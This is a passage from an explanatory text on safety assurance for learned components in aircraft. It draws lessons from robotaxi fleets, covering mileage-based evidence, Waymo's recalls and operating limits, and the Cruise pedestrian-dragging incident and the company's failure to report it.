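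Road vehicles gather evidence much faster than aircraft. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does better. If each of Waymo's 3,067 recalled cars drove 150 miles a day, they would cover that distance in about 18 months. A thousand airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years to accumulate the three billion hours needed to demonstrate a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

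Aircraft makers therefore cannot plan to demonstrate safety through service, and the method has limits even for cars. The evidence comes from driving on public roads, where people bear the risk before anyone knows whether the cars are safe enough. Software also changes faster than the evidence accumulates. Waymo corrected the faulty release after eleven weeks. At the same rate, its fleet would drive about 35 million miles in that time, a seventh of what the comparison needs.

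The human benchmark used for cars does not transfer well to aviation either. Fatal road accidents are common enough to provide a baseline, and the UN can require a car to match a careful driver. An airliner already has two trained pilots, air traffic control and collision-avoidance equipment, so matching an average pilot at spotting traffic would not be enough, as the earlier example of the traffic detector shows.

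Cars can stop when something goes wrong, which aircraft in flight cannot do, but stopping safely is less simple than it appears. In San Francisco in October 2023, another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, which ran her over and stopped. Koopman (2024) reports in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that the software misclassified the collision as a side impact, started to pull over almost at once without waiting for remote staff, and dragged her 20 feet. Pulling over was supposed to put the car in a state of minimal risk. Designers of an aircraft's fallback, such as a return to level flight or a diversion, likewise have to ask what could make that manoeuvre dangerous, especially after an accident has damaged sensors or caused the software to misinterpret the situation.

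Waymo could correct its cars in just twelve days because it owned all of them and updated them over the air. Aircraft of a single type belong to airlines in many countries, and each airline needs approved instructions and mechanics to install new software. This makes recalls a poor substitute for approving aircraft before they enter service, as does the number of people each one carries.

Aviation can directly adopt the practice of narrowing the operating conditions. When Waymo found that its cars might drive into standing water, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps before it had a finished correction (NHTSA, 2026). Later that spring, it restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes of errors near construction zones (NHTSA, 2026). An aircraft maker can prepare for the same step by dividing the ODD into parts that it can withdraw separately, such as dusk, haze or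 flight over water. Crews would then need training for each restricted version, and the safety assessment would have to cover the loss of the function in the withdrawn conditions.

Koopman's criticism of Cruise's response to a crash also applies to an aircraft maker or airline. Neither Cruise nor its contractors called the emergency services, although remote staff could see on video that the car had hit someone. Cruise kept its cars running and did not point out to regulators that the car had dragged the person. California suspended its permits three weeks later. Airlines already rehearse their response to accidents. If an aircraft uses a learned component, the exercise should include identifying the model version on board, preserving the images and deciding within hours whether the rest of the fleet can keep using the component.
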